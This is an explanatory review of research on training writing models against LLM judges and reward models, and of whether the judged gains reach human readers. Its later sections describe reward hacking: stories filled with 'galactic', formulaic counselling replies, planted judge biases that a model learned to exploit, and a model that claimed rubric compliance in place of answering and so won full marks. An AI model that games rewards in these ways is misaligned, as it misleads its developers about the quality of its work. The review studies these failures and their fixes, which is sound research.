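Rajendhran and colleagues recruited four freelancers through Upwork and kept two, based on their practice ratings and the quality of their written feedback. Both were native English speakers in the United States with experience in copyediting or freelance writing, so they were closer to expert than lay readers.

The team drew 20 prompts at random, eight from EQ-Bench Creative and twelve from LongBench-Write. POLARIS-9B, the original model and Qwen3.5-27B had each answered every prompt. After eight practice items, each reader rated all 60 texts from 1 to 5 overall and on qualities such as voice and coherence. The team didn't ask for side-by-side comparisons because it expected comparing two long pieces to be too tiring.

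The win rates come from those overall ratings. A model won a comparison when a reader rated its answer higher than the other model's, and equal ratings counted as a tie. With two readers and 20 prompts, each pair of models has 40 comparisons.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS-9B against the original | 23 | 9 | 8 | 67.5% | 55.0% to 80.0% |
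| POLARIS-9B against Qwen3.5-27B | 14 | 13 | 13 | 51.2% | 41.2% to 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B against the original | 22 | 8 | 10 | 67.5% | 52.5% to 81.2% |

By these readers' ratings, a $500 training run with a judge-based reward improved the small model about as much as tripling its size would have. The first interval lies entirely above 50%, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the result.

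The second row is weaker evidence than "on par" suggests, because the interval is wide enough that either model could be moderately better. All three intervals describe only how the result might vary with other prompts. They don't account for the chance that two other readers would have had different tastes, and these two agreed only moderately (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The two readers agreed most on whether a text did what the prompt asked (0.69).

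The texts were probably also too short to test the largest gain the judge measured, which was on stories of 8,000 words. One reader spent 9.3 hours on the 60 texts and the other 17.0, or about 9 and 17 minutes per text. An 8,000-word story takes around half an hour to read, so the readers can't have seen many of that length.

### How much of the judge's gain did readers find?

Elo ratings allow a rough comparison. Gemini 3 Flash compared texts by sixteen models on the EQ-Bench Creative prompts, and the resulting ratings were 1658 for POLARIS-9B, 1494 for Qwen3.5-27B and 1343 for the original. The 315 points between POLARIS-9B and the original give this expected win rate:

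1/(1 + 10^(−315/400)) = 0.86

Claude Sonnet 5's ratings for the same three, from its pool of five models, were 1042, 963 and 800.

| Comparison | Readers | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS-9B against the original | 67.5% | 86% | 80% |
| POLARIS-9B against Qwen3.5-27B | 51.2% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B against the original | 67.5% | 70% | 72% |

The last row leaves out POLARIS-9B, the model that the team had trained on a judge's scores, and there the judges and readers nearly agree. In the rows that include POLARIS-9B, the judges' figures are 10 to 21 points higher than the readers'. If the readers had simply been less consistent than the judges, their figure should have been clearly lower in the last row too.

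Ties don't explain the pattern either. Without them, the readers' win rates would be 72%, 52% and 73%, so POLARIS-9B would still do no better against the original than Qwen3.5-27B does.

The readers' win rate of 67.5% corresponds to a lead of 127 Elo points, which is about 40% of the 315 points measured with Gemini 3 Flash and about half of the 242 measured with Claude Sonnet 5. These shares estimate how much of the gain transfers to readers, but they are very uncertain. The interval around the readers' win rate alone is consistent with 11% to 76% of the Gemini figure.

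The other models' ratings suggest that POLARIS-9B did not just learn to score well with Gemini, although its lead was smaller with Claude as judge. In the five-model pool, GPT-5.4 led the original by 536 points with Gemini as judge and by 418 with Claude, so it kept 78% of its lead. POLARIS-9B kept 77%. If it had exploited preferences specific to Gemini, it should have lost a larger share of its lead than GPT-5.4 did when the judge changed. The difference between the judges' and readers' results therefore probably comes from a preference that both judges share, or from a difference between the two tests.

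The two evaluations differed in several ways, including their prompts. The Elo ratings come entirely from creative prompts, while twelve of the readers' 20 prompts came from LongBench-Write, which also asks for pieces such as a wedding speech or the background section of a research paper. POLARIS-9B was trained only on stories, which may have put it at a disadvantage on these prompts. However, when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged writing quality on LongBench-Write, POLARIS-9B still scored higher than Qwen3.5-27B, at 90.2 to 85.3.

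The judges and readers also gave their verdicts in different forms. The judges compared each pair on nine criteria, and each criterion counted as a separate contest. A reader gave one overall rating and could mark down a whole story for making no sense, however good its voice. GPT-5.4, which scored texts one at a time as the readers did, gave POLARIS-9B 70.3 on EQ-Bench Creative, Qwen3.5-27B 68.9 and the original 59.2. These scores nearly match the readers' result, with the top two models almost tied and the original clearly behind.

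The comparison gives good reason to doubt a 72% win rate over the larger model, but it can't show how much of the excess came from training on a judge and how much from comparing texts criterion by criterion.

### The faults that training left in place

The readers repeatedly complained about heavy language, with too much jargon and straining after specific detail, and about contradictions and confusing transitions. In one story, a reformed hacker describes a first date in the vocabulary of computer networks, with a "successful" handshake and "zero packet loss". One reader enjoyed the jargon but thought the good writing didn't make up for the story's faulty logic. The other got a sense of the man's inner life but very little sense of the date.

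GPT-5.4's marks show a similar weakness. The table gives its average marks for six faults on the team's 180 test prompts. 20 is the worst mark.

| Fault | Original 9B model | POLARIS-9B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak dialogue | 11.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Telling instead of showing | 13.9 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative | 8.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Amateurish | 11.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Purple prose | 15.5 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
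| Forced poetry or metaphor | 17.4 | 16.3 | 8.4 |

Training roughly halved three of the faults but barely changed the two that concern overwriting, even though the training rubric could deduct up to 20 points for overwrought language. Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that overwriting may be part of the original model's style and harder to correct with a short training run. Heavy imagery may also have gained enough points for voice and vivid scenes to offset the deduction for overwriting.

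Either way, the judge detected the overwriting. On EQ-Bench Longform, the two criteria for it make up only 40 of 240 points, so large gains in dialogue, plot and character outweighed a problem that readers kept mentioning. A developer who looked at the scores for each criterion could have predicted the complaint before hiring any readers.

The complaints about coherence would have been harder to predict. Readers tended to rate Qwen3.5-27B higher for coherence and prose craft, and POLARIS-9B higher for voice, depth and following the prompt. GPT-5.4 gave both models an average coherence score of 12.6 out of 20 on requests for up to 4,000 words. It scored different stories from the ones the readers saw, so the contrast is only suggestive.

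Individual texts show how noisy the evidence is. A ghost story by POLARIS-9B got 83 out of 100 from the automatic evaluation, with full marks for coherence. One reader rated it 4 out of 5 and praised its creativity, while the other gave it 1 and called it "just bizarre". The wedding speech got 95 from the automatic evaluation, and a 5 and a 2 from the readers. With two readers this far apart, we can't tell whether the judge or the harsher reader was the outlier.

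### Choosing the best of twenty revisions

A judge can also improve a model's output without retraining the model. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n texts and the judge keeps the one it scores highest. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tested this in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* with a reward model trained on professional edits.

The training data consisted of paragraphs that language models wrote and trained writers then revised. Each revised paragraph counted as better than its draft, and both versions had a quality score from 1 to 10. Because the two versions share the same content, they differ mostly in their prose, whereas two independent stories can differ in many ways at once and can both be bad. A thousand of these pairs were enough to train a fairly small model.

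The experiment had four steps:

1. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing.
2. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on the professional edits, revised each draft 20 times. They picked out weak phrases, proposed replacements and put them in.
3. The reward model scored the revisions, and the team discarded any that scored below the original draft.
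4. Professional writers ranked three texts: the draft, a random revision from those that remained, and the revision with the highest score.

Nine writers, recruited through mailing lists of leading American creative-writing programmes, took part. Three of them ranked each set of three responses by overall quality. The paper doesn't explicitly state that the texts' origins were hidden from them.

The drafts had an average rank of 2.26, the random revisions 2.09 and the top-scoring revisions 1.58, where 1 is best. Revising a draft therefore improved its average rank by 0.17, and using the reward model to choose the revision improved it by another 0.51, about three-quarters of the total gain. The true share may be a little higher, since the random revisions had already passed the filter in step 3.

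Larger differences in score also meant more agreement with the writers.

| Difference between two texts' scores | Writers preferred the higher-scoring text |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points or less | 55% |
| All pairs | 66% |
| More than 1 point | 72% |
| More than 3 points | 80% |

A developer could choose to replace a draft only when the revision scores at least a point higher. When the difference is less than half a point, the choice between them is close to chance.

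These results are much better than the 57% that Fein and colleagues found when crowd workers compared the best and worst of 64 generated stories. Several things might explain the difference. This reward model was trained on AI prose and its typical faults rather than on human stories from Reddit. The texts were also single paragraphs, and the readers had the same kind of training as the people who edited the examples.

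That last point limits how far the result applies to other audiences. The reward model had learned what creative-writing graduates dislike in machine prose, and other graduates agreed, but when Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the same model against public votes from LMArena, it matched only 51% of them. The selection also worked best on fiction and on GPT-4o's drafts, probably because the training examples were mostly fiction and included none written by Llama.

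Success at selecting from 20 revisions is encouraging for a reward model, but training is a harder test. Selection can only find text that the model already writes about one time in 20, whereas training can move the model towards prose it would almost never have produced.

### Two other rewards that readers checked

Li and colleagues used the reward model that matched 68.3% of screenwriters' choices to train a 72-billion-parameter story model, which had first learned from excerpts of published novels. On 300 new prompts, annotators preferred the model's stories from after the reward-based training to those from before it in 72.4% of comparisons, with 10.1% tied. Counting ties as half-wins makes this 77.5%.

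In a more informative comparison, the team trained a second copy the same way but with a score-only reward model, which had matched just 54.1% of the screenwriters' choices. Annotators preferred the first copy's stories 62.7% of the time. Since only the reward differed, this is good evidence that a reward model that matches people's choices more often produces writing that people like better.

Training with the weak reward model also seems to have produced little improvement. In a separate run, the team used it with ordinary GRPO, and the main model beat the resulting model 73% of the time. If these preferences behave like Elo ratings, a rough calculation suggests that the model from this run would beat the starting model in only about 56% of comparisons, against 77.5% for the main model.

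Li and colleagues don't report a judge-measured gain for the trained writer, so nobody can calculate how much of it transferred. They also don't say how many annotators took part or whether the annotators were blinded.

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), Wei, Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a much narrower task, writing Chinese greetings for occasions such as New Year or the purchase of a car. They report judges' and people's ratings side by side.

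The team's main reward was a prompted judge that labelled each greeting good or bad. To improve the judge, they used a second model to write bad greetings meant to pass as good. Whenever the judge got one wrong, a third model analysed the mistake and suggested what to watch for. The team then tested the judge on 2,000 greetings, half of which online users had often clicked on and copied. The judge was lenient, accepting 98% of the popular greetings but also about 27% of the unpopular ones.

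Human experts nevertheless saw almost all of the improvement it measured. The table shows the share of greetings that each side rated excellent.

| Greetings | Judge: before | Judge: after | Experts: before | Experts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common occasions | 56.0% | 96.6% | 57.6% | 95.0% |
| Less common occasions | 52.8% | 93.4% | 53.8% | 92.4% |

The judge's figure rose by 40.6 points in both rows, while the experts' figure rose by 37.4 points in one row and 38.6 in the other. By this measure, more than 90% of the gain transferred to the experts.

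However, greetings are an easy case because they are short and conventional, and a competent one may satisfy almost anybody. With 95% rated excellent, we also can't tell whether further training would have made the greetings worse or just more alike. Much of the gain didn't require a judge, since ordinary fine-tuning on examples raised the experts' figure to 90.0% for common occasions and 86.2% for the others. The judge-trained model was only five or six points better.

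Wei and colleagues also tried a reward model, trained on 7,896 pairs that a group of language models had debated and ranked. Training a model against it from scratch failed to converge. When fine-tuning on examples came first, the reward model worked nearly as well as the prompted judge, at 94.6% and 91.2% with the experts.

### The results side by side

| Study | Reward | Gain by the judge | Who read the texts | Gain by readers |
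|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash with a rubric | 86% expected win rate over the original | Two blinded readers, 20 prompts | 67.5% win rate |
| Li and colleagues | Reward model trained partly on screenwriters' choices | Not reported | Annotators, 300 prompts | 77.5% win rate |
| Wei and colleagues | Prompted judge of greetings | 41 points more rated excellent | Human experts | 37 to 39 points more |
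| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Reward model trained on edits, selection only | Highest score of up to 20 revisions | Nine professional writers, 100 drafts | Average rank from 2.26 to 1.58 |

The gains in the last column use different measures, so they can't be ranked. All four are in the same direction, which is strong evidence that judge-based rewards can teach models something readers value. But four successes are not a fair sample of what happens when developers train on judges, because a team whose readers disliked the new model would have less reason to publish.

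The four studies also use rewards with more human input than simply asking a model for a score out of ten. Wei and colleagues tested their judge against users' clicks, and two of the reward models were trained on data from professional writers. Rajendhran and colleagues added published stories to the training groups and revised their rubric after reading what earlier versions produced.

Other projects used different training methods. Writing-Zero used a reward model that compares pairs of texts. CrPO used preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse texts. RLMR combined a trained writing reward with checks on fixed requirements, and Writer-R1 added replay, which reuses earlier outputs during training. LongWriter-Zero trained a 32-billion-parameter model on separate rewards for length, quality and formatting.

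Rajendhran and colleagues retested LongWriter-Zero, and its reported gains didn't carry over even to another judge. GPT-5.4 gave its stories an average of −27.1 on the POLARIS rubric, far below the untrained 9B model's 18.5. The model wrote about 10,000 words whether the prompt asked for 2,000 or 12,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because LongWriter-Zero's developers had trained it for very long texts and a different style of prompt. It also repeated itself much less on tests where it wrote shorter answers. But on the story prompts, 58% of the lines in a typical output were exact copies of earlier lines, which any reader would have noticed within a few pages.

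## Why can a judge that agrees with readers still be a poor training target?

Researchers measure a judge's agreement with readers on a particular set of texts, but training changes what the model writes. A judge that is right more often than wrong will usually help a developer choose among drafts a model has already written. But a model trained on that judge drifts towards writing that no reader has compared, where the judge's mistakes may all be in the same direction.

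### How much readers gain from selection

A short calculation shows how much readers should gain from best-of-n selection, which is the easier case. Suppose a model writes many drafts for one prompt, and each draft has a judge score and a value to readers, both measured in standard deviations from the average draft. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and they rise together along a straight line, with some scatter. Their correlation, r, then describes how closely they match. A draft that the judge scores z standard deviations above average will, on average, be r × z standard deviations above average for readers.

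The share of pairs on which the judge and readers agree determines r:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At 50% agreement r is 0, and at 100% it is 1. The draft a judge scores highest out of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean by the judge's scores, so it should be 1.77 × r standard deviations above the mean by readers' ratings. The table applies this to three figures from the discussion of leaderboards: Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% on Reddit stories, the 53.9% that 14 judges averaged on AI-written pairs, and the 43% that Surge AI gave as the worst result for EQ-Bench's scoring. The last column shows how often readers would prefer the selected draft to a random one.

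| Agreement on pairs | r | Readers' gain from best-of-16 | Selected draft preferred to a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.66 | 1.17 | 82% |
| 53.9% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 43% | −0.22 | −0.39 | 39% |

A judge that agrees with readers 73% of the time is well worth using. If it agrees only 53.9% of the time, most readers would hardly notice the difference, and generating more drafts wouldn't help much. The highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts is about 3.24 standard deviations above the judge's mean score, but the gain for readers would be only 0.40 standard deviations. A judge that agrees with readers 43% of the time does worse than picking a draft at random.

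These numbers are right only if the agreement figure comes from random pairs of drafts like the ones the judge is choosing among, written by the same writer for the same prompt, and none of the three figures does. The first two also come from collections that left out close pairs, which makes a judge look more accurate than it would be on ordinary drafts. The correlation must also be as strong among the highest-scoring drafts as among average ones.

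These assumptions can fail badly, as the study in which crowd workers compared generated stories shows. LitBench's best reward models matched Reddit votes on 78% of pairs, which implies an r of 0.77. With that correlation, the stories a model ranked best and worst out of 64 would be about 3.6 standard deviations apart for readers, who should have preferred the top-ranked story almost every time. The workers chose it 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked story 41% of the time, which corresponds to an r of about 0.06. Some of the drop must come from the change of readers, because one worker's choice is noisier than a vote total. But the stories had also changed from human to machine writing, and the reward model had learned only from human stories.

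### Summaries that improved and then got worse

As long as r is positive and stays the same, optimizing harder for the judge's score always helps readers. This can fail in training because training, unlike selection, can take a habit the model rarely showed and spread it to everything the model writes. The judge's agreement with readers will have been measured on almost no texts with that habit.

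Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observed the consequences with human readers. The team, at OpenAI, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and a writing model then trained to raise the reward model's score. The reward included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

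reward = score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The smaller β is, the further the writing model can move from its starting point to raise its score. By varying β, the team produced models that ranged from lightly to heavily optimised. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written.

Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preference for the summaries fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined. For the most heavily optimised models, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

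The same method worked well with a later reward model and weaker optimization. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. So the experiment is mainly a warning about optimizing a reward too far, and gives little reason to avoid using one.

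Stiennon and colleagues also found that a reward model can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other and still have a bias that training could exploit. On summaries of news articles, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, and labellers matched one another 66.9% of the time. But when a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher in only 62.6% of cases, while people preferred it in 76.4%. The overall agreement rate did not reveal the model's bias toward longer summaries.

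A judge's agreement with readers can also fall without any exploitation. ROUGE, an older automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by models that had only imitated human summaries, but on only about 50%, the level of chance, for pairs written by the model trained on human feedback. That model was not trained on ROUGE, so exploitation is unlikely to explain the drop. Its summaries were probably good enough that the remaining differences had little to do with shared words. A developer who checks a judge only on drafts written before training may therefore be relying on an agreement figure that no longer holds halfway through the run.

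### The shape of the rise and fall

Plotting this curve properly takes more human comparisons than most teams can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a writing model against each small reward model and measured the "true" quality of the results with the large one.

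They measured how far the writer had moved by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. To calculate it, take texts by the new model, work out how many times likelier each one is under the new model than under the old, and average the logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed. With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fit the true gain R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

training: R = d(α − β log d)

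The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the decline sets in. (This β has nothing to do with the drift penalty above.) Invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4 give the following gains from training:

| Distance d | True gain R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 0.1 |
| 15 | −1.2 |

The gain peaks near d = 4.5 and vanishes by about d = 12, beyond which the trained model is worse than the one it started from. The small reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so the developer can't tell from that score when to stop. The team chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results of selecting from 60,000.

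Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a writing model could be optimised further against their scores before its quality fell. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger writing model gained less from optimisation, and its quality peaked at about the same distance from the starting model. A drift penalty like the one in the summarisation work had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

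Best-of-n selection and training both over-optimise, and training isn't always worse. Training changes the writer much more than selection does for the same improvement. But when the team compared the two methods at equal scores from the small reward model, training reached a higher peak of true quality.

Why does quality fall at all? Random error can't explain it. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. For a text that scores some distance above average,

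expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

This is the selection calculation in other units, and the fraction equals r². At 73% agreement it is 0.44, so readers would value 44 of every 100 points gained on the judge's scale. Noise alone could therefore explain a shortfall like the one in the POLARIS study, where readers found about 40% of one judge's gain. But the fraction is never negative, so a higher score would always mean better quality, though the improvement would be smaller than the score indicates.

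Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and nothing corrects it when the writer goes past the point where extra length helps.

Human ratings may not follow these curves, because the large reward model only approximates human preferences and may make some of the same errors as the small ones. The experiments also used general instruction tasks and GPT-3-generation models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the training formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferred and rejected texts, without a reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality, so it too had no human readers.

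Developers do not yet have a formula for how far they can optimize against a judge trained on a given amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

### A model that put "galactic" in almost every story

The clearest case in fiction comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on LitBench's prompts, using one of LitBench's reward models as the reward. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 stories per prompt. At intervals, the model wrote 96 stories for EQ-Bench Creative Writing, and a different model, GLM 5.2, scored them out of 100.

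The reward model's score kept rising, but the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all of the model's stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The model wrote out its reasoning before each story, and the share of that reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model scored only the finished stories.

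Reddit's voters may like space opera. If stories on a galactic scale did slightly better than average on the forum, the reward model could have learned a weak preference for them, which did no harm when few stories had that feature. This explanation is a guess, but training would amplify such a preference, as it did Judge B's preference for metaphor in the earlier example.

Baldo and colleagues tried to stop this during training with a growing and shrinking list of penalties:

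1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories with their scores. It looks for faults in the ones that the reward model favours.
2. It describes a fault precisely enough for a judge to spot it in a single story. A second check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it.
3. A smaller, faster judge reads every new story and counts how many penalties on the list apply.
4. The program subtracts half a point from the reward for each one.
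5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled stories trigger it.

For example, a story that scores 12.0 and triggers two penalties ends up with 11.0. It now ranks below a story that scores 11.4 and triggers none, so training steers the model away from the first story.

The method found 15 faults in the fiction, including dialogue that sounds profound but goes in circles, villains who give in after one short speech, and several sentimental epilogues in a row. The penalty for "cosmic-scale power creep", added at step 40, cites a story in which a sheep is the "world anchor" that keeps a continent from being destroyed.

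| Reward | Reward model's score, late in training | EQ-Bench, best checkpoint | EQ-Bench, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalised model scored lower with the reward model but higher on EQ-Bench, and it declined much less after its peak.

However, the outside measure was also a language-model judge, and no person read the stories, so the experiment shows only that one model's scores for the writing fell while another's rose. The same doubt applies to the success of the penalties, because GLM 5.2 both proposed them and gave the EQ-Bench scores. The model being trained was partly learning to avoid what GLM 5.2 marks down. Two more judges confirmed the benefit in a second experiment, on counselling, but the team didn't repeat that check for fiction.

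The word count is better evidence than the EQ-Bench score because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A writing tool that uses the same vocabulary in almost every story has a defect, but blinded readers who each see only one story might miss it.

### Why a better reward model didn't solve the problem

In theory, it should help to train the reward model to recognize the tricks that the writer has found. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting a run into k rounds and training a new reward model for each adds β × d × log k to the true gain. In the invented example above, four rounds would add 2.5 to the peak gain of 1.8.

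Baldo and colleagues tested one round of retraining in their counselling experiment, where a model replies to patients and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. After earlier training on that reward model alone, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and many contained several questions at once. An outside judge's rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37.

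The team collected replies that showed these habits and paired each with a better reply to the same message. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. The old model scored 78.48% on the usual test of preference accuracy, and the new one scored 78.61%.

Training against the new reward model failed in the same way. Its score kept rising while the outside rating rose and then fell. This time, the penalty method found mostly different faults, including very short sign-offs and praise for the patient's "useful" insights. The writer had apparently begun exploiting weaknesses that the new pairs didn't cover.

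The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on the test, but the writer exploited them in different ways. Test accuracy is therefore a very weak guide to which weaknesses a writer will find, or how much harm they will do. The result also suggests that a developer can't fix a reward model once and then leave it alone. It comes from one round of retraining on one private dataset, so it doesn't refute the calculation by Gao and colleagues, which assumed repeated updates during training.

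### Quality, bias and noise in a rubric score

Rubrics seem safer than reward models because a developer can read what they reward. But a prompted judge can have preferences that appear nowhere in its rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

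Noise largely averages out over many drafts, as it does on a leaderboard, but bias accumulates during training. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias term during training while average true quality stays flat or falls.

Two judges can agree with readers equally often and still differ as training targets, because their errors can come from noise or from bias. Suppose both are right on 73% of pairs. If one makes its mistakes at random, its signal is weak but unbiased, and training on it will be slow. If the other makes its mistakes because it favors a certain kind of sentence, training will produce more and more of those sentences. The agreement rate combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show which kind a judge makes.

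Nobody can observe the three parts separately in practice, so the team planted biases. They trained a small Qwen model on instruction-following and health questions, with a rubric judge's score as the reward. A second judge added half a point whenever an answer contained one chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The program recorded the score with and without the bonus, so the team could see when the two scores diverged.

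The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, and the table shows how soon. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a lower ratio means it was more common in bad answers.

| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
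|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The model was quickest to exploit features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. It took much longer to discover self-praise, which was associated with bad answers and so lowered its quality score even as it earned the bonus. Agreement figures can therefore miss the biases that the model exploited first. A judge that prefers something found mostly in bad answers will disagree with readers noticeably often, but a preference for something harmless barely affects agreement.

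Six runs with one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, and none of them involved fiction. The damage did extend to writing, though. On WritingBench, the model trained on instructions scored 4.4 without a planted bias and 3.9 or 4.0 with one. After health training, it scored 4.1 without a bias, 4.0 with a bias for blessings or certain words, and 3.3 with a bias for self-praise. A model graded WritingBench, and the "clean" score used as the measure of true quality also came from a judge, which may have had biases of its own.

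The team also built an AI agent that reads training logs and estimates when exploitation began, without being told which bias the team had planted. The best version's estimates missed the reference point by 20 steps on average. A developer could use such an estimate to choose which checkpoint to go back to, but it doesn't fix the reward.

### Three ways to repair a rubric

One fix is to change how the marks are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies the weighted sum as the problem, because easy criteria can make up for a missed important one. An answer about a sick baby might mention fluids and rest but fail to say that the child needs urgent care. If the three criteria have equal weight, it still earns two-thirds of the marks. The same kind of scoring let the overwritten college story beat its rival on EQ-Bench.

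The paper's method sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The sick-baby answer would now get no credit for the group with that clause. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on health questions. "Coverage" is its score on detailed criteria like those it trained on, and "appropriateness" is its score on doctor-written criteria that the team held back from training.

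| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered over a third of the loss in appropriateness, but the trained model still did much worse than the untrained one. Cutting the answers by 42% made no difference, so length wasn't the cause. A drift penalty restored appropriateness only when it was so strong that the model stopped learning.

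Writing showed no such collapse. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one in at least 98% of pairs, and grouping raised its score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing from 35.0 to 37.7. These results are encouraging, but the judges would also be nearly unanimous if they shared a taste for the prose that rubrics reward. It's also less clear how to group criteria for fiction, because many good stories have weak dialogue or almost no plot, whereas an answer that omits the ambulance has failed. Coherence is the most obvious candidate for a requirement that other strengths can't make up for.

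A second repair changes the model's starting point. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that one of their science models had learned to describe good answers instead of giving them. When asked for a physics derivation, it wrote that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, fully derived and in line with the rubric, and the judge gave it full marks. A search for such claims flagged 75.2% of the model's answers. When the team told the judge to ignore these claims and regraded the flagged answers, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

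That model had first imitated finished answers from a stronger model that could see the rubric. In the team's alternative, the smaller model writes its own answers, and the stronger model shows it, word by word, which continuations it would have preferred. Training on the rubric score begins only after this step. The search flagged 1.7% of answers from the model trained this way, and regrading lowered its average only from 0.894 to 0.889. A program can easily search for boasts like these, but a forced attempt at depth in a story contains no explicit claim for it to flag.

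The third repair is to find and fix faults in the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a separate quality check confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats up to seven times. Rubrics produced this way picked the preferred answer in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Training on them gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

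Those tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and safety, where a model can often confirm that an answer is wrong. For fiction, the quality check would have to catch faults that the first judge misses, and if the two shared the same taste, the bad story would pass. A human reader could do this check instead. Reading a few dozen stories written to fool the rubric is much less work than scoring a training run, and each story that fooled it would expose a weakness before a model had learned to exploit it.

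## How should a test with blinded readers be designed, and how many readings does it need?

A test can show transfer if blinded readers compare the same texts the judge scored, under rules set in advance. If readers truly prefer the new model 60% of the time, the test needs about 194 independent comparisons for a good chance of detecting the preference. If the true figure is 55%, it needs about 780. The POLARIS study had 40 comparisons for each pair of models.

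### Giving readers and the judge the same task

The judge and the readers should see the same texts, written to the same prompts, and answer the same question about them. Otherwise, a gap between their verdicts may come from the task rather than the training, as it may in the POLARIS comparison.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's study of author imitations is a good model for the procedure. They publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They also randomised the order of the pairs and, on every trial, which text appeared on the left, so that readers' fatigue and any preference for the left-hand text would affect both writers equally.

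Before anyone reads the texts, the team should remove everything that identifies a model but isn't part of the story. This includes written-out reasoning, opening lines such as "Here is your story", and formatting such as bold headings. If the team wants readers to guess the author, it should ask only after they have given all their verdicts, because a belief about authorship can change a rating.

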